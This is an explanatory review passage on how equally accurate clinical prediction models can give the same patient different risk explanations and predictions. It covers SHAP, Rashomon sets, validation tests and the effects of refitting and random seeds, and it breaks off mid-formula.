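# Explanation disagreement among equally accurate clinical prediction models, and what it means for validation and approval

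## What does it mean for two models to explain one patient differently?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. These estimates can help clinicians decide whom to test, treat or watch. For example, PREDICT estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer, and the ISARIC 4C model estimates the risk that a patient with acute covid-19 will deteriorate. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and note that very few have reached routine use.

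Clinicians who have to act on a predicted risk often want to know which of the patient's characteristics raised it, and by how much. Explanation methods now provide an answer for almost any model, but the answer depends on the model as well as the patient. Two models that perform equally well in testing can give the same patient the same risk but attribute it to different characteristics. This is called explanation disagreement.

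### Building and testing a model

A developer starts with the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. A fitting procedure sets the numbers inside the model so that its output matches those outcomes as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a traditional choice, these numbers are coefficients. The model multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results to a constant. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a risk of 50%, and negative log-odds to lower risks. Random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks replace the sum with a much more elaborate calculation.

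Almost any model performs better on the data used to build it than on new patients. Collins and colleagues demonstrate this with 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 clinical trial. They fitted a model to predict death within 28 days to random subsets of the data, using four real predictors and ten noise variables, and scored each fitted model on the same patients used to fit it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.815 with all the data, but scores from small subsets ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Resampling methods can correct for some of this optimism during development, but the firmer check is validation, which means testing a finished model on data that nobody used to build it.

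In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) evaluate their model for estimating the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on 2,188 patients from one region of a large trial and tested it on the trial's other 38,642 patients. They assessed discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the 0.5-to-1 score from the CRASH-2 example. Here it was 0.81, so in a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk about 81% of the time. They also checked calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. Predictions up to 15% matched well, but those above 20% were too high.

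Both measures depend only on each patient's predicted risk and actual outcome, not on how the model calculated that risk.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution describes how a model reached its prediction for one patient by assigning each input a share of that prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) shows a typical clinical display, a bar chart for "Patient 22" in which some inputs push a random forest's output up and others push it down. The contributions add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, which puts this patient's predicted risk about 36% below that of the "average" patient.

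SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. Imagine revealing a patient's inputs one at a time, in random order, with values from the population standing in for whatever is still hidden. The expected output moves at every step. An input's Shapley value is the average movement at the step that reveals it, taken over all possible orders:

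$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, no other additive attribution has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline. A missing input gets a share of zero. An input's share cannot fall if a change to the model does not lower that input's contribution in any combination with the others. However, the theorem leaves the choice of v open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

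*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two common ways to fill in the hidden inputs. The interventional version draws values from the whole population, regardless of the known inputs. The observational version uses values typical of patients who share the known inputs. The two versions are the same if the inputs are independent of one another.

For a linear model the formula then collapses to something a reader can check by hand. Let the output be a constant plus the sum of each coefficient β times its input x, and let μ be an input's population average. While input i is hidden it contributes βᵢμᵢ to the expected output, and once revealed it contributes βᵢxᵢ. Nothing else changes, so the square bracket has the same value for every group S. The weights sum to one. Therefore

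$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

or coefficient times (value minus average). Lundberg and Lee state this result for independent inputs. Chen and colleagues note that under the interventional version it holds for correlated inputs too, which matters for what follows.

### Creatinine and urea

Creatinine and urea are waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood. When the kidneys fail, both rise, so their levels are strongly correlated. Suppose two hypothetical models predict a bad outcome in hospital from these two measurements alone. In both models, c is creatinine and u is urea, each standardised so that 0 is the population average and 2 is two standard deviations above it.

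- Model A: log-odds = −2 + 1.0c + 0.2u
- Model B: log-odds = −2 + 0.2c + 1.0u

A patient has c = 2 and u = 2. Model A gives log-odds of −2 + 2.0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and model B gives −2 + 0.4 + 2.0 = 0.4, so both put the patient's risk at about 60%. A patient with average values would get log-odds of −2 from either model, a risk of about 12%.

Each model's output is 2.4 higher for this patient than for the average patient, and the explanation divides that difference between creatinine and urea. Both inputs average zero, so each one's share is its coefficient times its value. Creatinine's share is 2.0 and urea's is 0.4 under model A, and these are reversed under model B. A clinician looking at model A's bar chart would see mainly a creatinine problem with a small contribution from urea, while a clinician looking at model B's would see the opposite.

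Each chart correctly shows how one model's output depends on its inputs. It is a mistake to read that as a statement about the patient, whose kidneys are in the same condition whichever model the hospital bought. It can also be a mistake to infer from different attributions that two models work differently. The coefficients of A and B show directly that those two models do, but for a neural network the attributions are only indirect evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that low agreement between attributions does not prove that two models implement different causal mechanisms.

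A and B can be equally accurate if the population is symmetric, meaning that exchanging the creatinine and urea columns would leave the joint pattern of values and outcomes unchanged. Model B is model A with its two inputs exchanged, so across such a population the two models produce the same distribution of predicted risks among patients who have the outcome, and the same distribution among those who do not. Their AUC and calibration are therefore identical. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove more generally in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, under this symmetry, swapping two inputs leaves a model's expected error unchanged and swaps the importance of the two inputs. Their theorem concerns importance over a whole population, but for linear models the formula above extends the point to a single patient.

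Real laboratory values are never perfectly symmetric, but A and B still give similar predictions for most patients because the two measurements are correlated. The log-odds from A and B differ by 0.8 × (c − u), which has a standard deviation of about 0.36 when the correlation is 0.9. A validation study would need many patients to detect the effects of such a small difference. For the occasional patient with one high value and one normal one, however, the models' predictions differ noticeably, as do their explanations.

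### The Rashomon set

The observation that data can support many different models equally well predates SHAP. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses to one crime tell incompatible stories. His simplest example is a search for the best five-variable linear regression when 30 variables are available, which gives about 140,000 possible sets of five. He presents three equations with errors within 1% of each other. Together they use fourteen different variables, and only one variable appears twice. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions, each with about equal test error but a different picture of the data.

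Breiman worried about scientists who fit one model and infer nature's mechanism from its coefficients. A medical example appears in *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* (Kang, Rancati and colleagues, 2018), which cites a comparison by Fan and colleagues of five gene-expression models for breast cancer. Four of the five agreed significantly on patients' prognosis, though their inputs were very different.

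The formal definition came later. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\mathrm{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \,\}$$

The set contains every model f of a given kind 𝓕 whose expected error exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a tolerance ε. L measures error, and Z represents a patient drawn from the population, with inputs and outcome. The reference is usually the best model available, but it may be a rule that a hospital already uses. A and B have the same expected error in a symmetric population, so for any ε the set contains both or neither.

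Nobody can compute a model's expected error over a whole population, so in practice researchers use its average error on a validation dataset. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, did this for models of road traffic scenes and kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best performance. All 100 of their tree-based models qualified, but only 32 of 116 neural networks did, so the resulting set depends heavily on which models are considered. Calling models "equally accurate" therefore means little without stating the tolerance or naming a statistical test that fails to separate them.

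These sets are probably large in medicine. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise in the outcome makes them large. When cases with the same inputs can turn out differently, no model predicts very well and many models end up about equally good. Most clinical outcomes are noisy in this way, since two patients with identical records may fare differently. For some simple kinds of model, such as short decision trees, researchers can now list the whole set.

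### Telling explanation disagreement from its neighbours

Two explanations of one patient's risk can differ for reasons unrelated to the choice between equally accurate models. The table separates the cases by what stays fixed and what changes.

| | Stays fixed | Changes | For the patient with c = u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation disagreement | Patient, explanation method | Model, among equally accurate ones | Creatinine gets 2.0 under A and 0.4 under B |
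| Prediction disagreement | Patient | Model, among equally accurate ones | None: about 60% from both |
| Explainer noise | Patient, model, explanation method | Random sampling inside the method | None: the linear formula needs no sampling |
| Method disagreement | Patient, model | Explanation method | Under A, creatinine gets 2.0 or 1.28, depending on the version of SHAP |

The last row follows from the choice of v. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, the two measurements are jointly normal, and an analyst explains model A with the observational version. Learning that creatinine is 2 raises the expected urea to 1.8, so if creatinine comes first, it receives some of urea's credit and moves the log-odds by 2.36. If it comes second, urea has already predicted most of its value, and it adds only 0.2. The average is 1.28, which leaves 1.12 for urea. Model B gives the reverse. A and B disagree much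 less under this version, but they still rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version when the aim is to explain a particular model, partly because the observational one can give credit to an input that the model never uses. In their model of five-year mortality, body mass index received a share although they had left it out.

Explainer noise is easier to remove. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for models with many inputs, so most software estimates them from random samples, and a second run may give slightly different values. To avoid confusing this noise with real disagreement, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) used the same samples for every model in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, so two identical models would have received identical explanations.

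Their paper also shows why explanation disagreement needs a separate name from prediction disagreement. They trained 200 neural networks on artificial data with two inputs, varying only the random seed, and kept the top 3%, all with accuracy between 93.3% and 93.6%. At one point in the data, these networks agreed closely on the predicted probability, but their gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each input, pointed in very different directions. This can happen because a prediction is the height of a surface at one point and an explanation depends on the surface's shape around that point, so two models can match in height but differ in slope. Measuring how far two explanations differ takes further tools, since they can differ in the size, order or sign of the shares they assign to the inputs.

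Clinical researchers seldom have occasion to notice such disagreement. The guidance in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* is to apply SHAP after choosing the best model, when the other candidates are no longer being considered. An exception is *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, a study of adults in Indian informal settlements. A statistical test could not always distinguish the leading models by AUC, and the researchers then compared SHAP rankings across the top three.

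External validation would not reveal that one model attributes this patient's risk mainly to creatinine and the other mainly to urea. According to Riley and colleagues, the investigator applies the model as originally specified, without refitting it, and measures how accurate its predictions are. In a symmetric population, A and B would have the same AUC and the same calibration curve, apart from sampling error. The practical question for whoever validates or approves such a model is whether these results are enough.

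## Do equally accurate models predict the same risk for the same patient?

Equally accurate models often predict different risks for the same patient. Models A and B agreed about the patient whose creatinine and urea were both high, but the numbers in that example guaranteed it. When researchers rebuild a real clinical model many times, one patient's predicted risk sometimes barely changes and sometimes ranges from near zero to 80%. The variation depends largely on how many patients the developers had data on and how "equally accurate" is defined.

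### Deciding that two models are equally accurate

A validation study has a limited number of patients, so two models' performance scores will differ by chance even if the models would do equally well in the whole population.

The simplest way to allow for this is a fixed tolerance. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared a random forest with logistic regression for predicting death in intensive care, and required both to have an AUC within 0.02 of the best candidate model. The logistic regression fell 0.049 short, so Adu Bonsu treats the disagreement between the two as specific to that pair, since it may not hold for the Rashomon set. A tolerance is easy to check, but it doesn't account for chance. In a study with few deaths, replacing a handful of patients could change an AUC by more than 0.02.

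DeLong's test takes chance into account by estimating how much each AUC would vary from sample to sample. If both models score the same patients, an easy or difficult sample tends to move both AUCs together, so the test subtracts the shared movement:

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_1 - \mathrm{AUC}_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{AUC}_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{AUC}_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{AUC}_1, \mathrm{AUC}_2)}}$$

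A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Checking whether the two models' separate confidence intervals overlap leaves out the covariance and can miss a difference that the paired test would find.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) compared neural networks that classify medical images. They calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, around the best network's error rate, and treated any network whose interval overlapped it as indistinguishable from the best. How much worse a network can be and still qualify depends heavily on the size of the test set. With 156 breast ultrasound images, the best network of one type made 11 errors, and another could make 27 and still qualify. With 3,421 images of blood cells, the limit for one type was an error rate of 1.3%, against 0.6% for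 the best network.

Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that interval overlap is not a formal test, and also report McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test would distinguish a network with 11 errors from one with 27 on the same 156 images, regardless of which images each got wrong. In their data, for one type of network on abdominal CT scans, the interval method excluded only 2 of the 49 alternatives to the best network, while McNemar's test on the test images excluded 43.

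None of these tests can prove that two models are equal. A significance test assumes that they are and measures the evidence against that assumption, so almost any two models look equal on a small test set. The problem is worse in subgroups. Among the 158 subgroups that Adu Bonsu examined, heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score on an index that combines model disagreement with mortality, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, an investigator has to choose a tolerance in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it.

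### Equal AUC with unequal calibration

Halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking of patients, and so the AUC, unchanged, but it would make the risks badly wrong.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Its five models used the same six predictors and classified patients at a risk threshold of 2%. Ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression, a variant that shrinks the coefficients, both had an AUC of 0.84. Ridge regression put every patient above the threshold, while ordinary logistic regression put 31% of the patients without a clot (about 1,500 people) below it. For one patient, ridge regression predicted a risk of 2.8% and ordinary logistic regression predicted 1.1%.

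A neural network also reached 0.84. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe it as well calibrated, but in their figures about 5% of the patients whose risk it put below 2% had a clot. A calibration plot can look good overall even when the predictions are wrong at the low end, where this decision is made. The researchers also evaluated the models on the data used to build them, so a proper validation might have shown larger differences.

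Some prediction disagreement is therefore just miscalibration, which a good validation study would detect. But *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that two well-calibrated models can still disagree about the same patient. Calibration is a property of groups. Suppose one model puts a patient in a group where 10% have the outcome, and another puts the same patient in a group where 30% do. Both models can be right about their groups, and their calibration curves don't show which group is the better guide to this patient's risk.

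### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, 50 for each combination of dataset and network type. Within a combination, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, the interval method could not distinguish 998 of 1,000 networks from the best network in the same combination.

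To measure disagreement about one image, they calculated the probability that two networks drawn at random give it the same diagnosis. If M networks classify the image and n_c of them choose diagnosis c, this is

$$\mathrm{PPA} = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(n_c - 1)}{M(M-1)}$$

They rescaled the result so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means the greatest possible disagreement, and called a prediction unstable if it scored below 1. Predictions were unstable for 1.2% of blood cell images with one type of network and for 50% of breast ultrasound images with another.

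The second figure sounds worse than it is, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks differs from the rest. Two of these ultrasound networks chosen at random agreed on about 89% of images. The networks were also less equal in accuracy than the interval method suggests. On the test images, McNemar's test found a significant difference between the best network and 20 of the other 49. Even so, disagreement on roughly one image in ten is a lot when the random seed is the only deliberate difference between the networks.

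Disagreement between models tends to rise with their error rate. In theory, the expected disagreement rate for well-calibrated sets of networks roughly equals the error rate. The ultrasound networks, with an average error of 11.5%, fit this result well, but the chest x-ray networks do not. Two chest x-ray networks of the same type disagreed on less than 3% of predictions, although even the best network was wrong on about 16%. The networks were mostly making the same mistakes, so agreement between refits is weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

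### Refitting models that estimate risk

Statisticians had been studying the same problem in ordinary risk models, where predictions vary mainly with the sample of patients. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels of stability in a model's predictions: the average risk, the distribution of risks, the risks for subgroups and the risks for individuals. They simulated a population with an average risk of 50% and built 1,000 models, each from a different sample of 100 people. The average predicted risk stayed between 42% and 58% in 95% of the models. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%.

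With a recommended minimum sample of 385 people, the calibration curves were much more consistent, but individual predictions were still very unstable. Even with 5,000 people, predictions for someone at 50% risk varied by up to about 10 percentage points either way.

Developers have only one dataset, so Riley and Collins recommend bootstrapping. The developer draws patients at random from the original data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then repeats every step of model building. Doing this at least 200 times gives a range of predictions for each patient. The mean absolute prediction error is the average distance between a patient's original prediction and those from the refitted models.

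In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) repeatedly refitted a prediction model using data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. For a patient whose original predicted risk was 20%, refits using all the data predicted risks between 15% and 25%. With a random sample of 500 patients, the range was from about 0 to 80%. Yet 95% of the refits from the small sample had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82. The AUC summarises all patients at once, so large changes in individual risks can largely cancel out.

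These small-sample refits are not all equally accurate by a strict standard, because some of their AUCs differ by more than Adu Bonsu's tolerance and their calibration curves vary widely. Some would fail a large validation study. But a developer with 500 patients has only one of these models and cannot easily tell whether it is a good one.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the random seed. They refitted each type of model 100 times on new training samples, and 100 times on one fixed sample with new seeds, and applied every refit to the same 10,000 test patients. Their first measure is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks:

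$$\mathrm{ePIW}_i = Q_{0.975}(\hat{P}_i) - Q_{0.025}(\hat{P}_i)$$

Here P̂ᵢ is the collection of risks that the refits give patient i, and Q is a quantile of that collection. The other measure is the decision flip rate, the share of all pairs of refits that put the patient on opposite sides of a decision threshold τ:

$$\mathrm{eDFR}_i(\tau) = \frac{2}{B(B-1)} \sum_{b<b'} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{d}_i^{(b)}(\tau) \neq \hat{d}_i^{(b')}(\tau)\}$$

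B is the number of refits, and d̂ is 1 if a refit's predicted risk reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The rate is highest, at about 0.5, when the refits split evenly.

In simulated data, all the models were 72% to 74% accurate when trained on 500 patients and about 74% accurate when trained on 5,000. The table gives the average width of the range, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

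| Model | New data, 500 patients | New seed only, 500 patients | New data, 5,000 patients | New seed only, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 26 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random-order fitting | 24 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Logistic regression with polynomial terms | 41 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 39 | 11 | 13 | 7 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49 | 14 | 15 | 9 |

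Miller and Blume conclude that neural networks are much less stable than logistic regression, and that a new random seed can matter about as much as new data. Their figures support both claims only with qualifications. When the larger network was trained on 500 patients, new data produced more than three times as much variation as a new seed, and the two amounts were closer only with 5,000 patients. Logistic regression with polynomial terms was about as sensitive to new data as the smaller network, and logistic regression varied with the seed when its fitting procedure was random. The simulation also favoured simple models, because a logistic model generated the data.

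### When disagreement changes what happens to the patient

A wide range of predictions does not always affect care. In GUSTO-I, Miller and Blume found that neural network predictions varied most for high-risk patients. These patients' risks were well above the 7% threshold, so many stayed in the high-risk group whichever refit made the prediction. Near a threshold, a tiny difference can change the decision. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe someone who would choose a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 5% or more. The fitted model gives a risk of 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap refits is 4.7%, which would mean no biopsy.

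Some hospitals use predictions to rank patients for a limited service, so a change in the ranking can change who receives it. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) used Stanford health records to train ten neural networks for each of four kinds of unplanned hospital admission, changing only the random seed. They then simulated a care manager who contacts the highest-risk patients each month. Overall performance was stable between runs, but the lists of patients to contact changed, especially the short ones. In lists of 30 patients at risk of emergency admission, the proportion of women varied by about 10 percentage points across the ten networks.

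The rankings were least stable for diabetes admissions, where two networks ranked about 20% of patient pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 5% for logistic regression. Diabetes admissions were rare, with 701 positive examples among five million in the development data. For emergency admissions, the networks reversed only about 3% of pairs. For chronic lung disease, the networks ranked patients slightly more consistently than logistic regression did.

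Models can also have considerably different coefficients without disagreeing much about individuals. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models with different coefficients for predicting reoffending by prison inmates agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case.

Prediction disagreement affects patients directly. It can change the risk a doctor quotes, whether a patient falls above or below a threshold, or the patient's place on a list. Researchers can measure it for any kind of model by refitting the model and comparing the outputs, without an explanation method. A hospital could use the same check to refer patients to a clinician when several refits disagree. However, the check would not flag the patient with high creatinine and urea, because models A and B differ only in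 their explanations for that patient.

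## Where does explanation disagreement come from, and how is it measured?

Several models can be equally accurate, and the one a hospital gets depends on the patients in the training sample, the random seed, the settings and the type of model. Researchers have to separate the effect of changing the model on the explanation from random variation within an explanation method and from disagreement between methods. They also have to choose a measure of how far apart two explanations are, and that choice can reverse a study's result.

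### Predictors that can stand in for each other

Caraker and colleagues prove that no importance ranking of closely correlated inputs, such as creatinine and urea, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the order of importance in the model it describes, a stable ranking is the same for every equally good model, and a complete ranking has no ties. The proof considers two equally good models, one that relies more on creatinine and one that relies more on urea. A complete ranking has to put one of the inputs first, say creatinine. If the ranking is also stable, it puts creatinine first for the second model too, so it is not faithful to that model.

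How unequally a model treats two similar inputs depends on how it is fitted. Lasso, a form of regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated inputs, it captures most of the signal they share, so later trees use the other input less. In Caraker and colleagues' simplified model, the first input ends up 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio is 5.3, but in their simulations with real software it was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three splits deep. Random forests grow their trees independently, so differences in which input each tree favors largely average out.

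When Caraker and colleagues retrained boosted models on a breast cancer dataset, the models in 48% of pairs disagreed about which of two correlated inputs was more important, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. This figure is for importance averaged over all patients, not for explanations of individual patients' predictions.

### A different sample of patients

A new sample slightly changes every estimated effect, and when two inputs are correlated, a slight change can move much of the weight from one to the other. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives an example from the Framingham heart data, using bagging, which fits many models to bootstrap samples and averages their predictions. In one of these models, diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors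 according to SHAP, but in some of the others they ranked at the bottom. Because bagging relies on the average, its individual models need not be equally accurate, and some of this variation may come from weaker models.

### Random seeds

Neural network training has several sources of randomness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* varied three of them: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For each one, the researchers trained 100 networks while holding the other two fixed. They then took pairs of similarly accurate networks that assigned an example to the same class and counted how many of the most important inputs the two had in common.

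On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between explanations. It also tended to produce the fewest networks within a given tolerance of the best one, so a small Rashomon set does not guarantee similar explanations. On images, the three sources of randomness differed less. None of the data were medical; the tabular sets covered spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms.

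Retraining a model with a new random seed changes nothing if the fitting procedure makes no random choices. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, retrained XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, with different seeds on fixed splits of 20 datasets and got identical explanations every time. This is probably because the study used default settings, under which XGBoost doesn't randomly sample patients or inputs.

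### Regularisation and other settings

Many fitting procedures include a penalty on large coefficients, called regularisation. The type of penalty affects how a model shares weight between similar inputs. A third model, with a coefficient of 0.6 for both creatinine and urea, gives the same log-odds as A and B (0.4) for the patient with c = u = 2, but credits each input with 1.2. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1.04 for A and B but only 0.72 for the third model, so a strong ridge penalty favours the even split. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1.2 for all three models, so small differences in the data determine which one is selected.

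Bensmail (2025) found in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* that the strength of the penalty also systematically changes which genes rank highest in cancer classifiers of nearly equal accuracy.

### The choice of model family

In a linear model, creatinine's contribution to the prediction does not depend on the patient's urea. A tree-based model can learn that high creatinine matters more when urea is also high, so the contribution it attributes to creatinine changes with urea. Thackshanaramana argues that if the true relationship between predictors and outcome contains such interactions, explanations from tree-based and linear models will differ however much data is available.

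Thackshanaramana tested this on 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields, using four tree-based models and logistic regression. The study compared explanations only for cases that all five models put in the same class. It measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two explanations rank the inputs identically and −1 when the orders are reversed. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 88% of the comparisons with logistic regression, the three most important inputs were not the same.

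The model family probably matters, but this study may overstate how much. Models can put a patient in the same class while giving very different risks, such as 55% and 95%. Logistic regression was also less accurate on average (79%, against about 82% for the tree-based models), so a strict definition of equal accuracy might exclude it. Thackshanaramana used an exact version of SHAP for the trees and a sampling version for logistic regression, which could have added to the gap in agreement between same-family and different-family pairs. When LIME, another explanation method, replaced SHAP on five datasets, that gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Two neural networks also agreed only slightly more (0.55) than models from different families did (0.51 to 0.53).

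### Explainer noise and background data

LIME explains a prediction by creating random variations of the patient's data, running the model on them and fitting a simple linear model to the results. *S-LIME* (2021) shows that this randomness can change the explanation. It trained one random forest on breast cancer data and ran LIME on the same case 100 times, using 1,000 artificial cases and selecting five inputs each time. The selected inputs varied between runs, and even the top three came in different orders.

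SHAP has a similar problem. Software usually replaces hidden inputs with values from a background dataset, often about 100 patients drawn from the training data. Under model A, creatinine's share is 1.0 × (2 − μ), where μ is the average creatinine level. If the background patients happen to average 0.1 instead of 0, the share falls from 2.0 to 1.9. An error of that size is typical, because the standard error of the average for 100 patients is 0.1.

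Choosing a different kind of background patient changes the question the explanation answers. Suppose the analyst uses patients with kidney disease, whose creatinine averages 2. Creatinine's share is then zero, because this patient's level matches that group's average. This result is correct if the question is why this patient's risk differs from that of other kidney patients. Two hospitals using different background patients could therefore get different explanations from the same model for the same patient, without any error or random noise.

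### Method disagreement

Researchers studied disagreement between explanation methods before they paid much attention to disagreement between models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

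Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on tabular data, text and images. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Agreement depended heavily on the data and the methods. On images, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods had a correlation of about zero. The researchers also showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

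LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes give the same input different signs. *XALIGN* (2026) compares the three methods and traces their differences to the assumptions each one makes. For example, LIME's linear approximation can fail where inputs interact or data are sparse.

Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) found that high blood pressure ranked first of 12 inputs to a diabetes model under SHAP and last under permutation importance (*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*). Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when an input's values are shuffled among patients. If related inputs can stand in for the shuffled one, accuracy barely changes, which is a plausible explanation for the disagreement. But the study is weak evidence of how often methods disagree, because none of the correlations between methods was significant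 and the paper gives conflicting figures for them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a goal of training. Two models trained this way could still produce different explanations for the same patient.

### Measures of disagreement

Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed judged disagreement by which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought numerical values from different methods could not be compared. Explanation disagreement instead involves one method applied to two models, so the sizes of the shares can also be compared if the models' outputs are on the same scale.

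The table shows three hypothetical models' explanations of one patient. Each model puts the patient's risk 26 percentage points above the average.

| Input | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Urea | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Age | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sodium | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The vector distance treats each explanation as a point in space and measures the straight line between them:

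$$D(\phi, \phi') = \sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}$$

Between C and D, every share differs by 0.01, so the distance is 0.02.

Top-k overlap compares only the sets of the k most important inputs, T and T′, ignoring signs. The usual version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in either:

$$J_k = \frac{|T_k \cap T'_k|}{|T_k \cup T'_k|}$$

Model C's top three inputs are creatinine, urea and age, and model D's are urea, creatinine and sodium. Two inputs appear in both lists and four appear in at least one, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Krishna and colleagues' "feature agreement" divides by the list length, three, and gives 2/3, so overlap scores from different studies may not be comparable. Neither version accounts for order. Models A and B have a perfect top-two overlap because both lists contain creatinine and urea.

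Rank-biased overlap does take account of order, and gives more weight to the top of the list. It calculates the share of inputs in common among the first one, the first two and so on, then takes a weighted average. In the version that Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use for d inputs,

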